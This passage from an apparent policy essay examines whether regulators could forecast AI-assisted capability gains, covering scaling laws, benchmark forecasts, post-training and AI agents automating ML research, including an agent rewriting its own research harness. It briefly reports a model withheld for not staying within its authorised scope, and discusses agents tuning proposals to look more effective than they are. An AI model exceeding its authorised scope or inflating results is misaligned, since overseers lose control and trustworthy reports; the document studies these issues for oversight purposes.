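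Even after the attack, experts disagreed over whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its framework also calls for halting development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require the model to exploit a more severe vulnerability. OpenAI separately tested a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A regulator that measures finished models would still need a rule for unclear results, much as it would for vague forecasts.

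In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story. The reported concern was the model's behaviour, not how much AI had helped build it. The decision is some evidence that a company will withhold a model even after paying to train it.

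However, OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it still had the capability after giving up the release. By mid-November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline published alongside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It isn't clear whether the two models share a base. But under a gain threshold, a developer could shelve a model that was over the limit, train it further and release it under another name. To prevent that, a refusal after training would have to cover every model derived from the same weights and include the changes required before any of them could be released.

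## How well small training runs predict a large one

Estimating the jump requires a forecast both before and after training, because the developer never trains the full model on the old recipe. Extrapolating from pilot runs adds error, as does converting the predicted loss into benchmark scores. Post-training then changes those scores.

### From pilot runs to a predicted loss

The developer trains models of several sizes on different amounts of text and records the pretraining loss of each. It then looks for the values of e, a, b, i and k that make this formula fit the results best:

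loss = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and d is the number of tokens in the training data. The term a/p^i shrinks as the model grows, and b/d^k shrinks as the training data grows. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

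In an invented example, a pilot model has a loss of 2.5, with an e of 1.7 and parameter and data terms of 0.4 each. If i and k are both 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the parameter term, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and ten times as much data halve the data term. The formula then predicts a loss of 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1 for a run with both increases. Compute is roughly proportional to p times d, so this run needs a hundred times the compute of the pilot. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, would lower the loss to 1.9.

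### Tuning the pilot runs

Experiments on small models can produce a misleading scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and developers who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Researchers later traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, including tuning.

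Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much tuning a reliable law needs. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They fitted the formula to the best models they found with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then compared its predictions with the results of models with up to 268 million.

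With 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the badly tuned models added too much noise for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

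Small models need so many tries because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would have about a 28% chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and 73% at the larger one.

Uneven tuning could distort a forecast of the AI-attributable gain. A developer that wanted permission for a run could try 256 configurations for its old recipe and 4 for the AI's change, which would make the change look less effective than it is. The same thing could happen by accident if staff had spent years tuning the old recipe. An AI agent that tried hundreds of configurations for its own proposal would make the proposal look more effective than it is. A regulator should ask for both the results and the number of configurations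 the developer tried for each recipe.

A thorough search takes little compute when the models are tiny. When parameters and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses about as much compute as a thousand runs with 34 million. The same search would take a great deal of compute at the sizes a frontier developer would use for its last pilots. If each pilot took 10^23 FLOP, 256 of them would use about a quarter as much compute as a full run of 10^26 FLOP.

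Larger models need fewer tuning tries. Lourie, Cho and colleagues estimate that the expected error from tuning shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/γ), where n is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning how many independent settings affect the loss near its best value. Four times as many tries halve the error if γ is 4, and cut it to a sixteenth if γ is 1, the value it reached in their larger models. A developer could therefore spend most of its tries on the smallest models. It should also take more care at both ends of the size range than in the middle, because errors at the ends tilt the fitted curve and distort the forecast more. Nobody has yet tested this plan in full.

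### How far a fitted law reaches

The well-tuned law held over about one order of magnitude in model size, from 34 million to 268 million parameters, which is roughly a sixtyfold increase in compute. To see what happens beyond that range, Lourie, Cho and colleagues made several independent fits, each from 128 runs at four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of e varied widely.

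In the invented example, a second fit might put e at 1.5 instead of 1.7, with the rest of the loss falling from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first hundredfold increase in compute. Both fits give 2.5 for the pilot and 2.1 after that increase, so developers couldn't tell them apart from those two results. After two more hundredfold increases, the original fit gives 1.80 and the other gives 1.72. Developers can't estimate e well until the loss gets close to it, which happens only in models much larger than the pilots. If both recipes approach the same e, the problem is smaller for the gain than for either forecast alone.

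These results bear on how large a developer's pilots should be. The model in a full run of 10^26 FLOP is about thirty times larger than in a pilot of 10^23 FLOP, well outside the range over which forecasts held up in these experiments. It is ten times larger than in a pilot of 10^24 FLOP, only slightly outside that range. But the experiments used very small models. Forecasts might reach further at frontier scale, where tuning is easier, though the published evidence doesn't settle whether they do.

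### When equal loss means equal capability

Loss is useful to a regulator only if it tracks what a model can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or design. A developer can then show that one design is better than another without knowing what either will be able to do, because the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less compute to reach the matching capabilities.

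This stops working when the data change, because loss is an average over a particular body of text. Two models can have the same average while one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting stories. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on one of two text collections, C4 or RedPajama, by plotting their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their loss. RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when loss was measured on C4's web text, but C4 seemed better when loss was measured on programming code. The likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, so a model trained on it can reach a low loss on code while its general language ability is still fairly weak.

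An AI is an obvious source of proposals to change the training data, since it can filter text or write new text. If it replaced a tenth of the web pages with worked mathematics problems, the new model might do better at mathematics and worse at predicting ordinary web text. Comparing losses on web text would then show a negative gain, even though the change made the model more capable in a way that matters for AI research. To detect the improvement, the developer would have to compare benchmark scores directly, using pilot models large enough to score above chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept that small experiments have limited power to predict the results of data changes.

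### The dispute over benchmark scores

The usual way to convert loss into a score is with an S-shaped curve:

score = g + h / (1 + exp(s × (L − m)))

L is the loss, g is the score from guessing, and g + h is the highest possible score on the curve. The curve is steepest at a loss of m, and s determines how steep it is. On a test with four answer options, g would be 0.25 and h at most 0.75. With an s of 10, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 9 percentage points near the middle of the curve, and by very little at either end. Small errors in predicted loss can therefore cause large errors in predicted scores when a model is just starting to master a task.

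OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is an early example of a developer publishing a score forecast for a frontier model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which can show improvement on a problem even when a model still fails it most of the time. OpenAI also noted that larger models could do worse on individual problems while the average improved smoothly. The forecast covered one average on one kind of task, whereas a capability index needs forecasts for many kinds.

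Researchers disagree about how often such forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, reached a much more optimistic conclusion by leaving out loss altogether. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on 12 popular benchmarks directly from training compute C:

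−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times the compute would halve the logarithm of Q, which means taking the square root of the score. With each tenfold increase in compute, a model that scored 30% would rise to 55%, then 74%, then 86%. The formula traces an S-shape, so it can describe a benchmark on which models improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

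The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on the mathematics test GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method was off by 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for two versions of the usual two-stage method, which predicts loss first and then benchmark performance from loss. The two-stage curves could fit the smaller models very well but still extrapolate badly, which the team attributes to errors compounding from one stage to the next.

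In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a neural network trained on records of earlier training runs to forecast scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But the network uses scores from the first 20% of the run it is predicting, so it can't inform a decision on whether to start that run.

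| Study | Basis of the forecast | Tasks | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Pretraining loss | 46 | Shape of the trend across existing models | 39% of tasks predictable |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute | 12 | Runs with up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the run | 66 | The other 80% of the same run | Average error of 1.99 points |

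The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they define success differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a task as predictable only if its scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task on which models suddenly improve fails that test, but the Apple formula might describe its scores well. A task with noisy scores also fails, but a forecast could still be within 2 points if the scores hardly change.

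The choice of tasks and models matters too. The 46 tasks include some from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and the Apple team warns that scores on such mixtures can rise in steps. Its models all followed one recipe, and the main experiments used one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When the team trained models on C4 alone, their scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models from two research projects and found that the same benchmark could behave differently in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one project and followed a clean scaling law in the other. The projects also differed in minor ways, such as the number of answer choices they offered.

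The results suggest that a developer can predict scores to within a few points if it keeps its recipe and data fixed, uses benchmarks that its pilot models have already begun to solve, and extrapolates by less than a factor of ten in compute. Such forecasts are useful for ordinary planning but fall far short of what a gain threshold would need, because the regulator would want forecasts over a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in compute for a recipe that an AI had just changed. The largest Apple runs used roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/2,500 of a 10^26 FLOP run.

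### Average error and sudden jumps

A forecasting method can have a low average error and still miss the jumps that a gain threshold is meant to detect. If it is off by 1 point on 19 tasks and by 21 points on a twentieth, its average error is only 2 points. The twentieth task could be where the model suddenly became able to do useful AI research.

The average error also looks small when scores barely change. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Hu and colleagues found that always guessing the average score of earlier models gave an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve did only slightly better, at 3.6 points, and the neural network's error was 2.0. An error of a few points on such a test is little evidence of how well a method would predict a large change.

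Some methods leave out the data in which a jump would begin. The Apple team fitted its formula only to results at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is sensible, but it means the method makes no forecast for a benchmark until models have begun to solve it. The team adds that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. For a dangerous ability that no pilot model has yet shown, the pilot runs would all be below that level.

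Related evidence comes from training runs that failed. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 682 real runs to test how well language models and statistical methods could predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. They scored each forecaster from 0, for repeating the last observed value, to 1, for a perfect forecast. The best scored 0.70 on pretraining loss.

They then tested whether the same kinds of forecaster could tell 100 runs that eventually failed from 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the training budget left before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Excluding a monitor that simply read the measure used to define many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of them when allowed to wrongly flag one healthy run in five. Skill at predicting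 the smooth part of a training curve evidently didn't carry over to these failures, which are different from capability jumps but are also rare breaks in a smooth curve.

Combining many benchmarks into an index makes the overall score easier to forecast, because independent errors partly cancel out. This helps when a threshold is set in index points, but it also hides jumps on individual benchmarks. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a 40-point jump on one raises the index by only one point. A regulator worried about a particular ability would need a separate forecast for it, and forecasts are least reliable for single tasks.

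### How post-training changes the result

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining would leave much of the finished model's ability uncertain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models released from 2022 to 2026, many of which had started from the same pretrained models. Scores differed widely even among models with similar pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers therefore estimated the attainable score for a given amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that only 2% of such models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

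To see how long such estimates last, they fitted them to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four benchmarks, the share of new models above the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The main exception was mathematics, where the line kept moving up. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hard problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Better post-training probably explains part of that rise, though developers may also have trained later models of this size on more text.

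The stable results are encouraging, but the periods after the first each lasted only three months, and the researchers checked new models only within the range of compute they had already seen. They point out that a qualitatively new training method could raise the attainable score on any benchmark. A threshold on AI help is meant to catch this kind of change.

Pretrained models already scored close to the attainable level on a test of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast from pretraining therefore predicts a model's knowledge much better than its reasoning. Coding and research are probably more like mathematics, which would make such a forecast less useful to a regulator concerned with self-improvement.

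Developers can also forecast post-training itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning with a formula that levels off:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R0 is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. If R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 2, the model solves 40% of problems at M, 52% at twice that compute and 58% at four times.

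The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest. A larger model also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours, up to 45,000. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings and ended up worse, so early results alone would have been a poor guide. Across three repeats of the same run, the ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction, so a developer couldn't use one run to attribute a smaller improvement to a change made by an AI.

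These forecasts predicted performance on new problems from the collection the model was training on, which is easier to predict than scores on other tests. In some runs with small batches, where the model learned from fewer problems at each step, benchmark scores stalled while performance on problems like those in training kept improving. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar weakness when it extended two reinforcement learning runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The forecasts were consistently accurate for mathematics but less dependable for coding and planning.

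The forecast also depended on the choice of formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared a curve that levels off with one that keeps rising at a steady rate with each doubling of compute. The curves nearly match over the fitted range but diverge beyond it. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. A developer with only the early results would have had trouble knowing which curve to use.

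Zhao and colleagues got much worse results on reinforcement learning than Khatri and colleagues did. Their best forecaster scored 0.43 on reward curves, which track how well a model does on its training tasks, and the best curve-fitting method scored only 0.13. Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Khatri and colleagues used a stable training method, tested the model on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, and waited until about halfway through the run to make a forecast. Zhao and colleagues used noisy public records from more than 20 sources and gave their forecasters only the first fifth of each run. A regulator could ask developers for measurements like those Khatri and colleagues used, but a forecast made halfway through a reinforcement learning run comes after the developer has paid for pretraining and much of post-training.

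*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) comes closer to a forecast that a regulator could use before the full run. It fitted a scaling law to models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and used it to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models generally did better for the same compute, but the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute. The test covered only mathematics, and the 72-billion model was only a little more than twice the size of the largest model used to fit the law. The 72-billion model had also already been pretrained, whereas a regulator deciding before pretraining would have to predict the result of reinforcement learning on a model that did not yet exist.

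## Whether changes suggested by AI keep their effect at full scale

Forecasts of loss and benchmark scores mostly concern a single training recipe, but a gain threshold depends on the difference between two recipes. If an AI's change saved the same fraction of compute at every model size, a developer could measure the saving on tiny models and apply it to the full run without predicting either model's score. But the savings from many changes vary with size. Some changes help small models and do almost nothing for large ones, while others help more as models grow.

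AI agents have found changes that also worked on a larger model than the one they experimented on. But that model was still tiny by frontier standards, so most of the evidence about what happens at larger scales comes from changes that people designed.

### Four kinds of change

Changes are easiest to forecast when they make the training code run faster without altering what the model learns. METR (2026) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs. It sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on an AI chip. If the new code produces the same numbers, the loss after each training step stays the same, and the developer only has to measure the time saved, which it can do by training the full-size model on the real chips for a few minutes. A small pilot would be a worse guide, because a kernel that speeds up small models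 may save little time on a big one.

Some changes that speed up training also reduce how much a model learns from each step. The notes to nanochat's *Leaderboard* describe an example. nanochat is an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small language models, and its leaderboard ranks recipes by how long they take to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. In February 2026, Karpathy switched most of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster for chips to multiply. Each training step became slightly less effective, but the steps were enough faster that total training time fell by 4.3%. A developer would need pilot runs to learn whether the loss of precision does more harm in larger models.

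A gain threshold can also miss the benefit of faster code. If code runs 10% faster, the same chips can do 10% more training in the same time, but a comparison at equal FLOP would show no gain. A regulator that wants to count this kind of help has to compare the recipes at equal chip time.

Changes to a model's architecture or to its optimizer, the rule that adjusts its parameters in response to errors, affect learning directly, so developers need to pilot them at several model sizes. People developed the optimizer Muon through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss in the least time. According to METR, developers later used Muon in the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. An AI agent called Station has also set a speedrun record, by raising the minimum learning rate and adding a training phase on short stretches of text.

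Changes to the training data are harder to forecast because they break the link between loss and capability. Karpathy tried several other datasets for nanochat without success before a contributor found that NVIDIA's ClimbMix gave clear gains. He couldn't compare losses across the switch, and test scores, the alternative, were noisy. Seven identical runs on the new data scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them fell short of GPT-2's 0.257. Just reordering the data could improve the result slightly. If an AI had proposed the switch, comparing one pilot run on each dataset could easily have given the wrong answer.

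Post-training methods may be the hardest to forecast. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Athanor* that post-training has no easily measured proxy for the final result, because its stages minimise different kinds of loss. Developers can fit a curve to reinforcement learning when the recipe is fixed, but Zhou and colleagues know of no stable law relating post-training compute to benchmark scores once the recipe changes, as it does when an AI proposes a new method.

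### What agents have found so far

Karpathy's autoresearch software has an AI agent edit nanochat's training code, train a small model, and keep the edit if the model's loss on held-out text falls. In March 2026, he ran it for about two days on a model with 12 layers. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

He then applied the results to a model with 24 layers. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an efficiency multiplier of about 1.12 in chip time. Five identical runs averaged 0.269 on the test suite, well above GPT-2's score. The loss was slightly lower than with the old recipe, although the model trained on 8% less text.

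The agent had searched only on the 12-layer model, so the 24-layer runs did test whether its changes transfer to a larger model. But a 24-layer run at the start of the leaderboard used only 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and later runs trained on less text. A full run of 10^26 FLOP would use more than two million times as much compute as that early run.

A second round cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. In the Hacker News exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy said he had told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent found new architecture features as well as better settings, and some of the features helped. People had already published those ideas, so the AI may only have saved Karpathy time.

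*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested whether a team of agents searches better than one. Three agents propose experiments and six run them, all sharing a record of successes and failures. Each experiment trained a small model for five minutes on one chip and measured its loss in bits per byte of text. The team reduced the loss from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent needed 65.

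In a second comparison, both systems started from a recipe that the team had already improved to 0.9777. The team made seven more accepted improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent made none in 100. One of the team's seven recalibrated the starting recipe's noise level, which is hardly a better way to train, and another made the compiled code run better. With a five-minute limit, faster code lets a model take more training steps, so the final loss mixes gains in speed with gains in learning, which can scale differently.

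The main text reports no test of the winning recipe on a larger language model. Gao and colleagues did test transfer in another field. They used one dataset to develop a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, then applied it unchanged to all 217 datasets in a benchmark. The average rank correlation with the laboratory results rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This is good evidence that an agent's discovery can work outside the task it came from, but it is little evidence of whether one would keep its effect in a larger model.

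Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search. Over about two weeks, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made around 10,000 training runs, all at 124 million parameters. They could change the optimizer and related settings but not the architecture or the data. The best recipe reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The contest scores only the number of steps, so a recipe with slower steps could win while using more chip time.

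The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods, and the winning recipe relied heavily on optimizers that people had posted during the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. METR found a similar pattern in the main speedrun, where 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. Four were credited to an AI agent and a person, and METR judged that none of the four was a deep idea. METR also noted that four records are too few to show a difference between agents and people, whose recent contributions looked much the same.

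Agents' most impressive result is in post-training. Zhou and colleagues gave eight GPUs each to four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and had them post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. In 104 hours, for about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six development tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's official post-trained version had scored 66.5.

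The agents might have tuned their recipe to those six tasks, so Zhou and colleagues also scored the model on other questions that tested the same skills, whose existence was hidden from the agents. The model scored 48.2 on these, against 47.9 for the official version. Its lead was 0.8 points on the visible tasks and 0.3 on the hidden ones, which doesn't suggest much tuning to the test. But which model ranks higher depends on the measurement rules. Under the rules used during the campaign, which allowed shorter answers, the official version led by 0.3 points.

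This result may not carry over to a frontier model. The agents couldn't use a stronger AI as a teacher, but they trained on public examples of reasoning, many of which came from stronger models. A company post-training the best model in the world has no stronger model to copy. The agents also checked their data for length, format and difficulty but rarely for correct answers, and wrong answers might matter more for a model that is already better than its data.

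Agents can also improve the software they run on. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote a research agent's harness, the code that controls what the research agent tries next and what it remembers. In eight days it made 99 proposals, seven of which raised the harness's score on private tests from 0.703 to 0.778. A harness that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The agent's final version also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks didn't cover.

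This search didn't change how any model was trained. It also graded every candidate harness with only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the grades don't show how much a harness would help a stronger model. Under a gain threshold, a better harness counts as diffuse help because it may speed up all later research without appearing in any recipe.

| Experiment | What the agents changed | Model used in the search | Test beyond the search |
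|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | Training code and settings | 12 layers | Same changes on a 24-layer model |
| Gao and colleagues | Architecture, optimizer and schedule | Small model, five-minute runs | Some repeats with a new random seed |
| Prime Intellect | Optimizer and settings | 124 million parameters | Repeats at the same size |
| Zhou and colleagues | Post-training data and methods | 4 billion parameters | Hidden questions for the same model |
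| Srikanth and colleagues | Research agent's harness | Gemini 3 Flash, not retrained | Four outside benchmarks |

### Changes that shrink or grow with the model

Human-designed changes show that a single small pilot can be very misleading. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of starting training with smaller random parameter values. The change lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. A developer who tested only the smaller model and expected the same benefit in the larger one would have overestimated it by a factor of about 17.

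The gain came back when the researchers changed two other parts of the design that had been suppressing it. A regulator should therefore be careful about approving a run just because the effect of the AI's change seems to fade at larger scale. If somebody later finds out why it fades, a second, apparently minor change could restore the whole effect.

Karpathy ran into a simpler version of the same problem when he tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. He settled on about half a million tokens for the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. He then wrote a rule that sets the batch size according to the number of layers. A change suggested by an AI might likewise fail at full scale only because one of its settings needs to grow with the model. A developer can fix that if the pilots cover enough sizes to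 reveal the pattern.

Other changes become more valuable with scale. METR cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains have come from such changes, including the transformer and the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. METR expects that speedrun ideas with this property, which Muon seems to have, can transfer to frontier models, while tricks that work only on small models probably won't.

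Gains that grow with scale are the more dangerous kind for a threshold, because small pilots underestimate them. A developer may also discard a change with such gains early because it looks worthless, so the record of agents' findings on small models may omit some of the changes that would matter most in a large one.

Even careful pilots can leave it unclear whether a change helps or hurts. Lourie and colleagues showed this with the placement of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the model's internal numbers within a workable range. The original design put them after each block of computation (post-norm), while most developers now put them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle which placement was better. An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data.

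Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to each design, and checked the laws on models with 134 million parameters. They tried at least 128 configurations of each design at every size. Pre-norm did better throughout the range they tested. At larger scales, the laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same one. The two versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the experiments couldn't show which assumption was right.

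They still preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where scaling laws are most reliable. That seems a sensible way to choose a design, and it matches what developers do today. But a regulator has to judge the size of the gain at a particular scale, and here whether the gain is positive or negative depends on one unverified assumption. A developer asking for permission could pick the assumption that made the AI's change look weaker, so the regulator should ask for the forecast under both.

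### Extrapolating from two sizes

The problem also arises when the pilot runs give the same result. Suppose a change suggested by an AI has a measured efficiency multiplier of 1.2 at both 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, meaning the old recipe would need 20% more compute to match it. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.02 in the base-10 logarithm, or about 5%. The developer draws a straight line through the two points and extends it to the full run at 10^26 FLOP.

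Let y(20) and y(21) be the logarithms of the two multipliers. The line continues for five more steps of the same size, so

y(26) = y(21) + 5 × (y(21) − y(20)) = 6 × y(21) − 5 × y(20)

Both measured values are log(1.2), or 0.079, so the line is flat and the forecast is again 1.2. But the formula multiplies one measurement error by 6 and the other by 5. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the forecast is 0.02 × √(6² + 5²) = 0.156. The 95% interval is 0.079 ± 0.306 in logarithms, or multipliers from about 0.6 to 2.4. The change might more than double the value of the compute or make the new recipe worse than the old one.

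Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the slope. If the developer knew the multiplier was the same at every size, it could average the two measurements, and the interval would run only from 1.13 to 1.28. Two pilots so close in size can't establish that the multiplier is constant. A true rise from 1.2 to 1.3 between them would be little more than one standard error of the difference, so the developer could easily miss it. If the rise continued at that rate, the multiplier would reach 1.9 in the full run.

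A larger pilot would narrow the interval considerably. If another pair of runs at 10^24 FLOP also gave 1.2, with the same precision, the interval would be 1.04 to 1.38. But the calculation still assumes a straight line, and the small-initialization result shows that a change can run into a new obstacle as the model grows.

Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to the capability index. A multiplier of 1.2 then adds 0.8 points, and even the upper end of the wide interval adds only 3.9. If the limit is 5 points, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3.2, the regulator could approve this change despite the poor forecast.

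A collection of small changes is harder to judge. If six changes each had a multiplier of 1.2 and their effects multiplied, the combined multiplier would be about 3.0, a gain of 4.8 points. If the developer tested all six together in pilots at the two smaller sizes, the interval would run from 1.7 to 7.8 points. With the additional pair at 10^24 FLOP, the interval would narrow to 4.1 to 5.4 points, which still includes the limit.

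### Whether it matters that an AI proposed the change

A pair of pilot runs tests a change in the same way whether a person or an AI suggested it, and a model trained with the change will be equally capable in either case. AI authorship matters for the forecast mainly because agents can try so many changes.

If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, random variation will make the best of them look, on average, about 2.5 standard errors better than the old recipe. With the measurement error in the example above, that is an apparent multiplier of 1.12. The speedup from Karpathy's first round happened to be the same size.

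The same effect exaggerates changes that do work. Suppose that the true effects of an agent's proposals average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the logarithm, half the measurement error. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a change's true effect is

measured effect × 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²) = measured effect × 0.2

A change with a measured multiplier of 1.12 would then have a true multiplier of about 1.02 on average. A forecast that started from the measured value would overstate the gain even before any extrapolation, and could lead a regulator to refuse a harmless run.

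Luck in the first test doesn't carry over to a new one, so rerunning the winning changes gives a fair estimate of their effect even if the agent chose them from thousands. The 24-layer test matters so much for autoresearch because the number of accepted changes proves little. If an agent kept every change that looked at least two standard errors better, 700 useless changes would yield about 16 accepted changes, close to the 20 or so that autoresearch's agent kept. The 24-layer test's five new runs on a larger model are good evidence that the changes worked as a set, though not that each one did.

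Some of the other searches also guarded against lucky results. Gao and colleagues' system repeats an experiment with a second random seed when the improvement is small enough to be noise. If the second run only has to beat the unchanged recipe, though, a change with no effect will pass about half the time. The speedrun that Prime Intellect's agents entered requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, because contestants could otherwise submit the result from their luckiest seed.

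Agents also tend to keep adding components and rarely try removing one, as Prime Intellect found with its own agents. When it had them remove parts of the winning recipe one at a time and adjust some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of the final 60-step lead over the human record. The gain came from removing components that were doing harm. Testing every combination of 20 changes would take about a million runs, so in practice a developer has to test the complete set at several sizes and then leave out a few suspicious parts.

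A change can also raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In the protein task, Gao and colleagues asked their agents for a method that ranked mutations better. The agents found one, but squared error on the measured values rose from 0.605 to 0.611. The agents also checked every language-model experiment against the same held-back text. After dozens of such checks, a recipe may be partly fitted to that text, so the loss on text the agents had never used would be a better basis for a forecast.

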